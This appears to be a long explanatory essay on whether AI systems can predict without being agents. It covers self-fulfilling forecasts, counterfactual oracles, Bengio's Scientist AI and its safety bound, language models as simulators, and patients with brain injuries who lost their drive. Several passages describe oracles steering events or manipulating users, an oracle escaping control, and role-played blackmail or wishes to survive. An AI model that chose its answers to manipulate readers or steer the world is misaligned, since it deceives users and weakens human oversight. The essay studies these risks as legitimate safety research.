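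The way the company looks for improvements affects how strongly scoring after publication favours the run. Raising a published forecast from 0.10 to 0.12 slightly increases its error, and a forecast has to reach about 0.72 before it scores better than 0.10. A company that made only small adjustments would therefore stay at 0.10, while one that compared very different forecasters would find 0.98.

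The forecaster can also reach 0.98 without the company selecting for low error after publication. Suppose the company publishes 0.60 for every bank by mistake. Nearly all the banks then have runs, and the forecaster learns to give 0.98 when the company fits it to the new records. The next year's records match this forecast. Consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of published forecasts never influence which forecaster the company ends up with, rules out both routes to 0.98.

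Telling the forecaster to be truthful wouldn't settle which forecast it should give, because either one would come true once given. If it accounts for this, it needs another criterion for choosing between them. If it chose the forecast with the lower expected error, it would predict the run. To choose the forecast that keeps the banks open, it would need a goal about banks, which most customers would probably welcome.

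### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about this kind of problem. The makers of a forecasting system intend it only to be accurate, but its answers shape events. "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise," a character warns. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists a second problem from the story, a push towards a more predictable world. This also happens in the bank run, where the high forecast scores better because it makes the outcome nearly certain.

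John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a reason to doubt that such a system would manipulate anyone by default. The system's model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, but the system need not identify it as itself. Similarly, a bank forecaster might learn that runs tend to follow high published forecasts without recognising that its next forecast will be one of those published forecasts.

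This is a good reason to doubt that a forecaster would reason its way to causing a run. It doesn't apply when a company selects forecasters by their scores after publication, because the chosen forecaster needs no model of itself and could simply output 0.98 every time.

### Answering as though nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed an oracle that gains nothing from self-fulfilling answers. In a small, random share of cases, which they call erasure events, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. Its reward is

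R = I × S(F, o)

- F is the quantity that the question is about, and o is the oracle's answer.
- I is 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F, such as minus the squared error.

Suppose the bank forecaster works this way, its forecasts are erased 1 per cent of the time, and a run has a probability of 0.10 when no forecast is published. A forecast of 0.10 then scores an average of −0.01 × 0.09 = −0.0009, and a forecast of 0.98 scores about −0.01 × 0.86 = −0.0086. The panic that a published 0.98 would cause can't improve the forecaster's score, because only forecasts that nobody reads are scored. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world doesn't affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to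 change that state.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned to predict the unseen profits almost perfectly. For a company that would have made 6, it forecast 6, and the company went on to make 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been right once people read it, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training did not push the network towards that number, because it learned only from forecasts nobody saw.

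So a counterfactual oracle can be wrong about what will actually happen, but its users sometimes want this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. Suppose another bank will have a run with probability 0.90 unless a regulator lends it money, which would reduce the probability to 0.05. The regulator will lend only if the forecast is at least one half. No published forecast can be accurate, because a forecast of 0.90 leads to the loan and a forecast of 0.05 doesn't. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.90, the regulator lends the money, and the bank probably survives.

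The design has some awkward requirements. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, people must test the treatment when an erasure happens, or the answer can't be scored. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

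Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is an extremely intelligent agent that would escape if it gained by doing so. Their design removes any reason for the oracle to choose an answer for its effect on readers. The oracle may still choose answers for the reward they bring, so the design depends on a scoring system that it can't manipulate. Their other proposal, restricting an oracle to a short list of harmless answers, doesn't remove the incentive to influence readers. People read those answers before the outcome, so a simple "yes" could still start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that such an oracle may be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

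### Text as a way of acting

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that high-level cognitive ability can in theory be separated from agency, and that an oracle might answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of its own. They still expect the most influential systems to be autonomous, mainly because human oversight is slow and costly.

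But they add that an oracle that interacts with a persistent world, such as a language model that answers questions, "is an agent" whose possible actions are pieces of text. The two claims are compatible because they use different senses of "agent". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, define universal intelligence in a way that counts anything that takes in observations and sends back outputs as an agent. In this broad sense, every question-answerer acts, but it doesn't follow that it chooses its text for the effects the text will have.

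Genewein and colleagues also argue that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to control the world and to manipulate its users into asking easier questions. The incentive arises because the goal covers later questions as well as the current one. Suppose a user asks each day either whether a fair coin will land heads or whether the sun will rise. The best possible forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 for the coin and practically zero for the sunrise. An oracle that minimises its average error over a year would gain by making its answers about coins so tedious that the user stopped asking for them. An oracle that minimises only its error on the current question gains nothing by influencing the next question.

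Participants in the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's post had already raised this point. One worried that an oracle would try to influence later questions, and another replied that one that cared only about the current question would have no motive to do so. But such an oracle could still start a bank run, because the forecast that causes the run also has the lowest expected error on the current question.

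## Prediction: whether a system can model agents without being one

Anything that predicts people well has to take their goals into account. To predict that a chess player will sacrifice a bishop, for example, a system may need to infer that she is trying to trap the king. But a detective can work out why a poisoner chose arsenic without wanting anyone dead, so a system that could infer the goals of millions of people would not necessarily acquire goals of its own.

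The Scientist AI is the most developed design for a system that understands goals without having any. Its main architect is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it.

### The three pillars of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a conscious but paralysed person with locked-in syndrome has none. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should be enough to prevent this. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, but its only affordance is to state probabilities, and they aim to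 train it to have no preferences.

By their test, a system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts emails into spam and ordinary mail doesn't pass if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if the training counts spam double. This is a weak sense of "preference", because a filter trained this way will be biased towards labelling emails as spam but won't try to change how much spam people send, so it has no world-directed goal. The test is still sensible for designers, since a bias in a system's answers can push its users in one direction.

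Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system needs persistent memory to keep track of a goal, so theirs starts afresh with every question. This gives limited protection, because a forecaster can push events in one direction without remembering anything. For example, one that always puts the chance of a bank run at 0.98 pushes every bank towards a run.

### From claims to probabilities

The 2025 paper contained no equations, but in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument for the Predictor, the central part of the system.

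The first step changes the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, including boasts, lies and threats. The Scientist AI's training data would record most text as something that somebody said. In one of the paper's examples, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and leave open whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be recorded as facts. If a robot in a novel says "you must not switch me off", the Predictor learns that a novelist wrote this line, and has to explain why.

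For every recorded claim, the system must also consider whether the claim is true, as one possible reason why somebody made it. Suppose an advertisement says that a cream cures baldness, and that such a cream has a 1 per cent chance of working. The seller would make the claim with probability 0.9 if the cream worked and 0.6 if it didn't (all these figures are invented). The chance that it works is then

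0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 0.015,

so the advertisement is nearly worthless as evidence. Now suppose that a careful trial reports success instead, which would happen with probability 0.8 if the cream worked and 0.05 if it didn't. The chance rises to about 0.14. A model that imitated the advertisement would go on praising the cream.

The second step is to fit the Predictor to a Bayesian posterior, meaning a set of starting beliefs updated on all the data. As in Solomonoff induction, the starting beliefs favour simpler theories. These beliefs and the data determine one correct probability for each question, so a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly could not choose an answer based on the effects it would have. In practice, a neural network can only approximate the posterior.

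Some theories in the posterior will describe people with plans, because people with plans wrote most of the text. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the winning theory is unlikely to contain a hidden aim of its own, because the aim would make the theory longer without helping it explain the data. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

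### Training that ignores consequences

The third step is consequence-invariant training. It forbids choosing between forecasters by what happens after their forecasts are published, which is how the company in the bank example chose. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, but it can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

The data for a later version may include records of what followed earlier answers. This looks like a loophole, so the design closes it by treating each published answer as an intervention. A bank run that followed an alarming forecast then counts as evidence about the effects of alarming forecasts, not as evidence that the bank was weak. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that when several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program around the Predictor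 chooses between them.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on swapping futures that the starting beliefs treat alike. In their example, a marker moves one place left or right along a line at each step. The published forecast influences the marker, so any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for "right" becomes the true probability. A Predictor that has the goal of getting the marker to +5 could forecast 75 per cent when the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent when it is to the right. But the line is symmetric about zero, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 75 per cent at +3 must forecast 25 per cent at −3, which pushes the marker away from +5.

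The paper acknowledges a gap in this protection. A Predictor that always pushed the marker towards 0 would meet the definition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes steering only where the world contains a suitable symmetry. The definition also applies to the training process, and a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors.

### Where the agency goes

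The Predictor only gives probabilities, so anything else the system does must come from the program around it, which the paper calls the Scaffold. People write down and audit the Scaffold's criteria. *AI Safety* (2026), which fits the Scientist AI into a wider set of safeguards, gives the example of a scaffold proposing to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast what the patch might do, and other controls would decide whether to install it.

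The Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of some harm, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the system gives no answer and 2 per cent if it answers, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89, or by about 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the Scaffold would withhold the answer. The guardrail does choose outputs by their consequences, but it uses a rule that people can read.

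### The safety bound

Training might still produce a bad Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They prove that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group when untrained networks with random settings are grouped by nearly equal error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which wouldn't rule anything out.

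The proof takes only a few lines once we assume that C exists, as the paper acknowledges, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small C is that training does not take consequences into account, so it does not directly favor the dangerous networks. The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In a talk called *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put this in terms of volume, arguing that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

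The paper gives the example of a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To make 100 healthy users seriously ill, the chatbot might need the Predictor to let through 100 harmful replies to each user, which is 10,000 wrong judgments. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

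Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny value of R comes entirely from assuming it. Suppose that one Predictor in a thousand underestimates slow psychological harm in general. Such a Predictor would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, so R would be at least one in a thousand. The best reply is that the design requires training to include questions about harm, so a general tendency to underestimate it should raise the error. This helps only if the questions cover slow harms well enough. Bengio and colleagues also accept in the appendix that R might not be tiny if harmful errors barely affect the training score.

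A Predictor with this blind spot would be dangerous even without goals, so the objection weakens the claim that the design is safe more than the claim that it has no goals. A hidden planner inside the network is more relevant to whether the design has goals. One such planner could also produce thousands of coordinated errors, so counting errors doesn't show that such planners are rare.

### What the bound leaves open

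The argument also holds only if nobody has rigged the starting beliefs or the data, and if the posterior gives enough weight to the relevant dangers. Even then, individually acceptable answers could together cause harm, so developers would have to check the guardrail over a whole period of use.

Bengio and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It only partly addresses the possibility that a network contains knowledge its answers don't reveal. For example, a network could learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "most people would accept X". They give reasons to expect that the true meaning would explain the data better, but present this as an assumption to test.

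Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar error, but failing to find them would not show that R is small. The paper sets requirements for turning text into recorded claims but doesn't give a finished method. Nobody has yet built the full system, and the argument can't establish how capable it would be.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, predicts that even a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. One route to such failures is a loop that Bengio and colleagues themselves warned about in 2025, in which a user could keep asking the Predictor what to do to reach a goal, carry out its answers, and tell it what happened. This would create an agent whose intelligence came mostly from the Predictor.

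### Who chooses the questions

A common objection is that a system can't compete with agents unless it runs experiments, looks things up and adapts to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can do these things without the Predictor doing them, because the Scaffold or a person gathers information and gives it to the Predictor as part of the next question.

This reply moves the choices to other parts of the system, so it matters how those parts choose. One part is the Explainer, a trained network that suggests statements worth considering. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will last ten years. The Explainer might suggest "there is a hidden crack". If the Predictor gives a crack a probability of 0.3, and puts the bridge's chances of lasting at 0.5 with a crack and 0.95 without one, its answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815. If the Explainer never suggests a crack,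 the answer may well be too high.

The Explainer therefore has to decide what to think about, as Yudkowsky said every reasoner must. Its training selects for results by favouring suggestions that make the Predictor more accurate, but those results are better estimates inside the machine. The Explainer is thus at most an agent with respect to its own computations, or perhaps only the training process that produced it was goal-directed.

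Choosing experiments comes closer to acting on the world. The 2025 proposal includes a network that suggests experiments, favouring those expected to give the most information about which theory is true. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A succeeds with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, while experiment B succeeds with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. On average, A removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and B about 0.03, so the network would suggest A far more often.

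A system that proposes experiments does choose its outputs for what will happen when someone follows them, since an experiment reveals nothing unless someone runs it. The system might learn more by interfering with the source of its data than by proposing a legitimate experiment. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk, and propose to exclude such interference from the experiments the system may consider, to describe the AI's own computation as outside the imagined world, and to screen every suggestion for harm. But a person still has to say which subject matters, because an experiment on beetles may remove as much uncertainty as one on cancer.

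The reply to the objection is therefore convincing about the Predictor but not about the whole system, which the 2026 paper accepts may be agentic. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio now believes that newer research shows how to turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. If the extended design works, the agent's goals would be written where people can read them.

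### Language models and the characters they write

Language models are existing predictors, although they predict text rather than the truth of claims. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that further training or a suitable program around it can make it goal-directed. By 2026 they were also stressing that a model may imitate human drives when it imitates human writing.

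In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a text predictor is a simulator and that the characters in its text are things it simulates. The laws of physics govern how a burglar's hands move as he picks a lock, but they don't have his goals. Similarly, one model can continue a speech by a saint or a swindler, and can simulate characters with almost any aim.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it fairly thinks of an object at the start. A language model may reply that it has thought of one, answer a series of questions, and then name a mouse as the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. The model played someone who had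 an object in mind, but it had never settled on one.

This is good evidence against taking what a character says about itself as a report on the model. But to predict a chess master's moves, a model has to find the moves a master would find, which may require actually searching for ways to win. The simulator view is right that winning need not be the model's own aim, because the same model can go on to predict a beginner's blunders. But while it is predicting the master, part of it may be working towards checkmate.

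The difference between playing a character and sharing its aims also matters less once the model's text can affect people. If a model playing a blackmailer can send email, the victim gets a real threat. Shanahan and colleagues made much the same point about a system that only plays at wanting to survive.

Later writers have concentrated on the helpful assistant, the character that most users meet. In *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had asked models to play an assistant but had barely described its inner life, leaving the models to fill in the rest. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, proposes that models learn from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Marks and his colleagues leave open whether the assistant's aims are the only ones in the system. The original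 essay was mainly about models that had only learned to predict, so it can't settle that question for today's assistants.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see what it is aiming at. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

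Lindsey and colleagues found activity that stood for "rabbit" in a language model before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Although the model writes one word at a time, it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a different line that led sensibly to "green", although that didn't rhyme.

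By the definitions used here, this is a represented goal. The model represents the word the line has to end with, and that representation shapes the words before it. When the researchers changed the target word, the model also changed the words leading up to it, so it was doing more than reproducing a stored line.

Planning a rhyme isn't evidence of a world-directed goal, because the rhyme is part of the model's own output. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model cared whether anyone read the poem. The model may have learned to plan by learning to predict text. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the words leading up to it, so a model that guessed the rhyme early would predict those words better. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further as an assistant, and the experiment doesn't show which stage of training taught it to plan.

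### Why agents need world models but not the reverse

A capable agent seems to need something like a predictor inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a switch. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. A world model is a table that gives the probability of each next state after each action.

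Richens and colleagues show how to recover this table only from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, at most k openings or more than k. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If it chooses "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 40, it behaves as though the door opens between 20 and 40 per cent of the time. By trying other values of k, we find that it switches near 30, so the probability is about 0.3.

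If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals, this is about 0.07. With 10,001 subgoals it falls to 0.007. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, whether or not anyone meant it to have one. But an agent that pursues only immediate results just needs to know which action is best now, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

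The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to master far fewer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method for recovering the probabilities from agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was low, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

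The theorem implies that agents have world models, but it doesn't follow that a system with a world model is an agent. A robot that knows the door opens 30 per cent of the time still needs a goal to decide whether to push it. It should push if its goal is to have the door open and leave it alone if its goal is to have it shut, and it can use the same table for either goal. Richens and colleagues note that planning requires both a world model and a goal.

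Even the agents in the theorem need no goals of their own, since someone gives them one with each request. But Richens and colleagues also point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good plans for any well-defined objective, without further experience. As with AIXI, turning a very good predictor into an agent might therefore take little extra work.

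## Minds without aims: thought experiments and brain injuries

Philosophers distinguished knowing from seeking long before robots existed. But someone who never acts on what she knows may still want things, so we need a stranger case to show that a mind could think well without seeking anything.

### Aristotle and Hume

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought moves us to act only when it is directed at some end. A doctor may know which herb brings down a fever, but she won't pick it unless she is trying to cure someone. This supports the claim that knowledge isn't enough for action. Aristotle also recognised theoretical thinking, which doesn't lead to action and succeeds simply by being true. He didn't say that theoretical thinkers seek nothing, though, and his *Metaphysics* begins by saying that all people by nature desire to know.

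David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone can never be a motive for action, because we use it only to find out what is true. In one of his examples, a merchant uses arithmetic to add up an account, but he cares about the total only because he wants to know how much will pay the debt. A merchant who meant to cheat his creditor could use the same figure. So Hume's argument supports the view that two people could agree on every fact and still want opposite things.

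Hume called reason the slave of the passions, which leaves open whether anyone could reason without wanting anything. He also counted curiosity as a passion, so he thought people who pursue truth for its own sake are acting on a desire too.

Not everyone accepts Hume's separation. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes the "Humean theory of motivation", on which motivation always requires desire, and notes that some philosophers think beliefs can sometimes motivate. The belief usually proposed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is the judgement that something is good. If these critics are right, a machine that learned what is good might start acting on it. Yudkowsky expected something similar in 1999, when he thought a machine's choices would follow from its knowledge. But the critics don't claim that believing 7 × 8 = 56 motivates anyone, so on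 either theory a reasoner with no views about what is good would do nothing.

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and are very interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires, but they can't move and have no tendency to try. One of them might hope all morning for sunshine and be pleased when it comes at noon, without showing either feeling.

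Strawson was attacking the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. If the Weather Watchers really desire sunshine, that theory is false. Roughley gives a more ordinary example in *Wanting and Affect*. A mother may want her child to apologise without any prompting from her, in which case acting to bring about the apology would defeat the purpose.

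The story separates mind from action much better than it separates mind from desire. A Weather Watcher has no outputs to select, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here and has no world-directed goals. But it wants sunshine, because Strawson wrote that desire into the story. It may even perform mental actions. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) explains that Strawson was concerned only with behaviour that others could observe, not with things like mental arithmetic.

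One objection is that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act. If someone gave one of them an arm and a lever that parted the clouds, it would presumably pull the lever. Strawson answers that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, in Milligan's example, a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would do so if someone arranged it into an opera lover.

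Milligan thinks the conditions can't include new beliefs about what is desirable or how to get it, either. If they could, Gandhi would count as disposed to mass murder, since he might have killed people if he had come to think it right. At most, Gandhi was disposed to become disposed to kill. Milligan cites Smith (1998), who treats this distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. Milligan replies that we need the distinction to judge character, because someone already disposed to murder is corrupt, while someone who might acquire the disposition is at worst weak.

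The comparison with the chemicals is a little unfair. Turning the chemicals into an opera lover would require adding the love of opera, but a Weather Watcher with a new arm would pull the lever because of a desire it already had. So the action-based theory may survive in some form. Even then, the Weather Watchers wouldn't be an example of a mind without desires, because both sides agree that they want sunshine.

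Strawson thought that desire is essentially linked to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley replies with the kind of thought experiment that Strawson used to argue that a mind need not be able to act. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, which can no longer feel pleasure or displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. Roughley thinks the core of wanting is an attitude that one could express as "Let it be the case that…". For example, office cleaners who say they want to empty your bin needn't be looking forward to it, because they have accepted a standard that came from their boss.

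We could also take away the standards. These creatures would notice that the pressure was falling and expect rain, but they would neither welcome the rain nor mind it. Roughley doesn't describe such creatures, but he says that wanting depends on believing and that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting. If he is right, a creature could have beliefs about the weather without having wishes about it.

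The common saying that beliefs "aim at truth" need not give the indifferent watchers an aim, since a thermometer reading is also supposed to match the temperature, and the thermometer isn't trying to make it match. A more serious difficulty is that the original Weather Watchers' interest in the weather determined what they thought about. The indifferent ones would need something else to determine this, such as a fixed rule or whatever reached their senses. A creature that thinks well without seeking anything is easy to imagine because a story doesn't have to explain how the creature's mind works.

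### Patients who start nothing

Some brain injuries come closer to a real test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people whose injuries had removed their dispositions to act might be real counterparts of Strawson's creatures. The condition is called auto-activation deficit, loss of psychic self-activation or athymhormia. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start movements. The French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined "athymhormia" in 1922, from Greek words for mood and impulse, to describe certain psychotic patients. Yudkowsky borrowed the word for the title of his 2005 message about a machine with knowledge and no drives.

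The neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues in Paris described the first of the modern cases. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) reports on a healthy young man who fell ill after a wasp stung him in 1968. The illness left him with a "mental vacuum" but no anxiety. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) later reported eight patients with damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the pallidum, part of the basal ganglia. They had lost their drive but kept their intellect. In scans of seven of them, the prefrontal cortex was less active than the rest of the brain.

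A group in Marseille found the same condition in three people who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. One was a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest before she came home. They found her still there after sunset. Another day she lay down under a beach umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she stayed in the same place as the shade moved away.

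Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes two patients whom he and Michel Poncet first reported in 1988. Both had small strokes affecting the left and right caudate nuclei, which are also part of the basal ganglia. The first patient, a retired police officer of 64, made no plans, never asked for food even after more than 24 hours without it, and ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. He said he wasn't sad and had no thoughts. He was fully conscious and well oriented, and his test results were normal except for moderate difficulty with two tests of frontal lobe function.

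The second was a university professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning. Over seven years of appointments, he never began a conversation. He sat in silence until the neurologist asked a question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said, "no idea, no question, no thought at all." His memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high.

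But he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and the examiner says only whether each choice is right. After 50 attempts, the professor still hadn't found the first rule. Someone with no drive may fail in this way when he has to come up with ideas and try them out instead of answering a question. A later case makes that explanation less certain.

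### Drive and reasoning can recover separately

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a 26-year-old kitchen aide, LD, for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. At first he spoke and acted only when someone prompted him, and he said his mind was empty. Four months after the overdose, he had so little initiative that the examiners couldn't complete their tests. They tested him more fully at 15 and 36 months.

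| Test | 15 months | 36 months | Normal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning puzzles | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Longest list of digits repeated | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Words recalled after a delay, without cues | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Words recalled after a delay, including with cues | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Card-sorting rules named correctly | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Card sorting with explicit cues | 24 | 24 | 23 |

LD remembered and sorted about as well as anyone when given cues, but recalled few of the words without them. Between the two examinations, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He chose films to watch, went shopping and said that he was dreaming again. Yet he could name only one more sorting rule than before. Lack of drive therefore can't fully explain his difficulty, and it may not fully explain the professor's either.

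The opposite pattern also occurs. A 58-year-old travelling salesman in Habib's review had two small strokes in the thalamus, which is connected to the basal ganglia. At first he lost drive and had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. His memory and reasoning gradually recovered over the first year, but he still spent his days in bed or in an armchair unless somebody urged him to do something. Together with LD's recovery, his case is good evidence that drive and reasoning depend on partly separate systems in the brain.

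Most people with damage to these areas don't develop the condition. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) reports a general loss of initiative in 28 per cent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10 per cent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the pallidum. The well-known patients are therefore a small, striking selection, and "intellect intact" describes some of them much better than others.

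### Whether the patients want anything

Laplane thought these patients had lost a general mechanism for activating the mind. Habib thinks the damage breaks a connection between emotion and action. If Habib is right, something may still matter to a patient without moving him to act, which would make him rather like a Weather Watcher.

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tested an explanation of this kind. In one task, patients squeezed a handgrip as hard as the experimenters told them to. In the other, they could win more money by squeezing harder. After the brain damage, how hard they squeezed no longer depended on the money. This fits the idea that the patients have trouble turning an expected reward into effort, even when they can make the same effort on request.

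The professor's own description is harder to classify. He said, "I do things just because I ought to," and he ate only "by principle". He had few desires left on a theory that ties desire to pleasure, but he still had some on Roughley's theory because, like the office cleaners, he was acting on standards he accepted. Some of Laplane's patients also had compulsions, including one who felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, which is a represented goal that nobody had given him. These patients had lost most of their aims, but probably not all.

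### What prompted reasoning shows

The patients' answers are evidence that, at least in a human brain, the ability to reason can survive the loss of nearly all self-generated goals. The police officer, for example, did normally on most tests at a time when he wouldn't even ask for dinner.

But the police officer had spent 64 years wanting things, and he learned to speak and reason during that time. His case shows that reasoning can continue after most of a person's drive has gone, but leaves open whether it could have developed without any drive.

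The patients also take up the examiner's goals. To answer a question, a patient has to keep it in mind and reject answers that don't fit, so for about a minute he has a goal the examiner gave him. A system that only answers questions could work the same way. The Marseille group reported that their patients tended to stop what they were doing unless somebody kept prompting them, and the salesman stopped as soon as people stopped encouraging him. The tests consist mostly of short tasks with an examiner in the room. Nobody has shown that such a patient could work for a week on a hard proof after a single request.

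These patients' silence between questions is evidence that reasoning does need drive. If it didn't, we might expect them to sit still and think, as the Weather Watchers do, but many say that they think of nothing. This suggests that the human brain uses some of the same machinery to start a thought as to start an action. The evidence is limited because it relies on the patients' own reports, and someone with no drive to search his memory might answer "nothing" for that reason alone. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) also notes that only some patients report this emptiness.

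Even if the emptiness is real, the shared machinery could be specific to brains rather than necessary for reasoning. A theorem prover also does nothing between problems, but once started, it works without further prompting for as long as its program runs.

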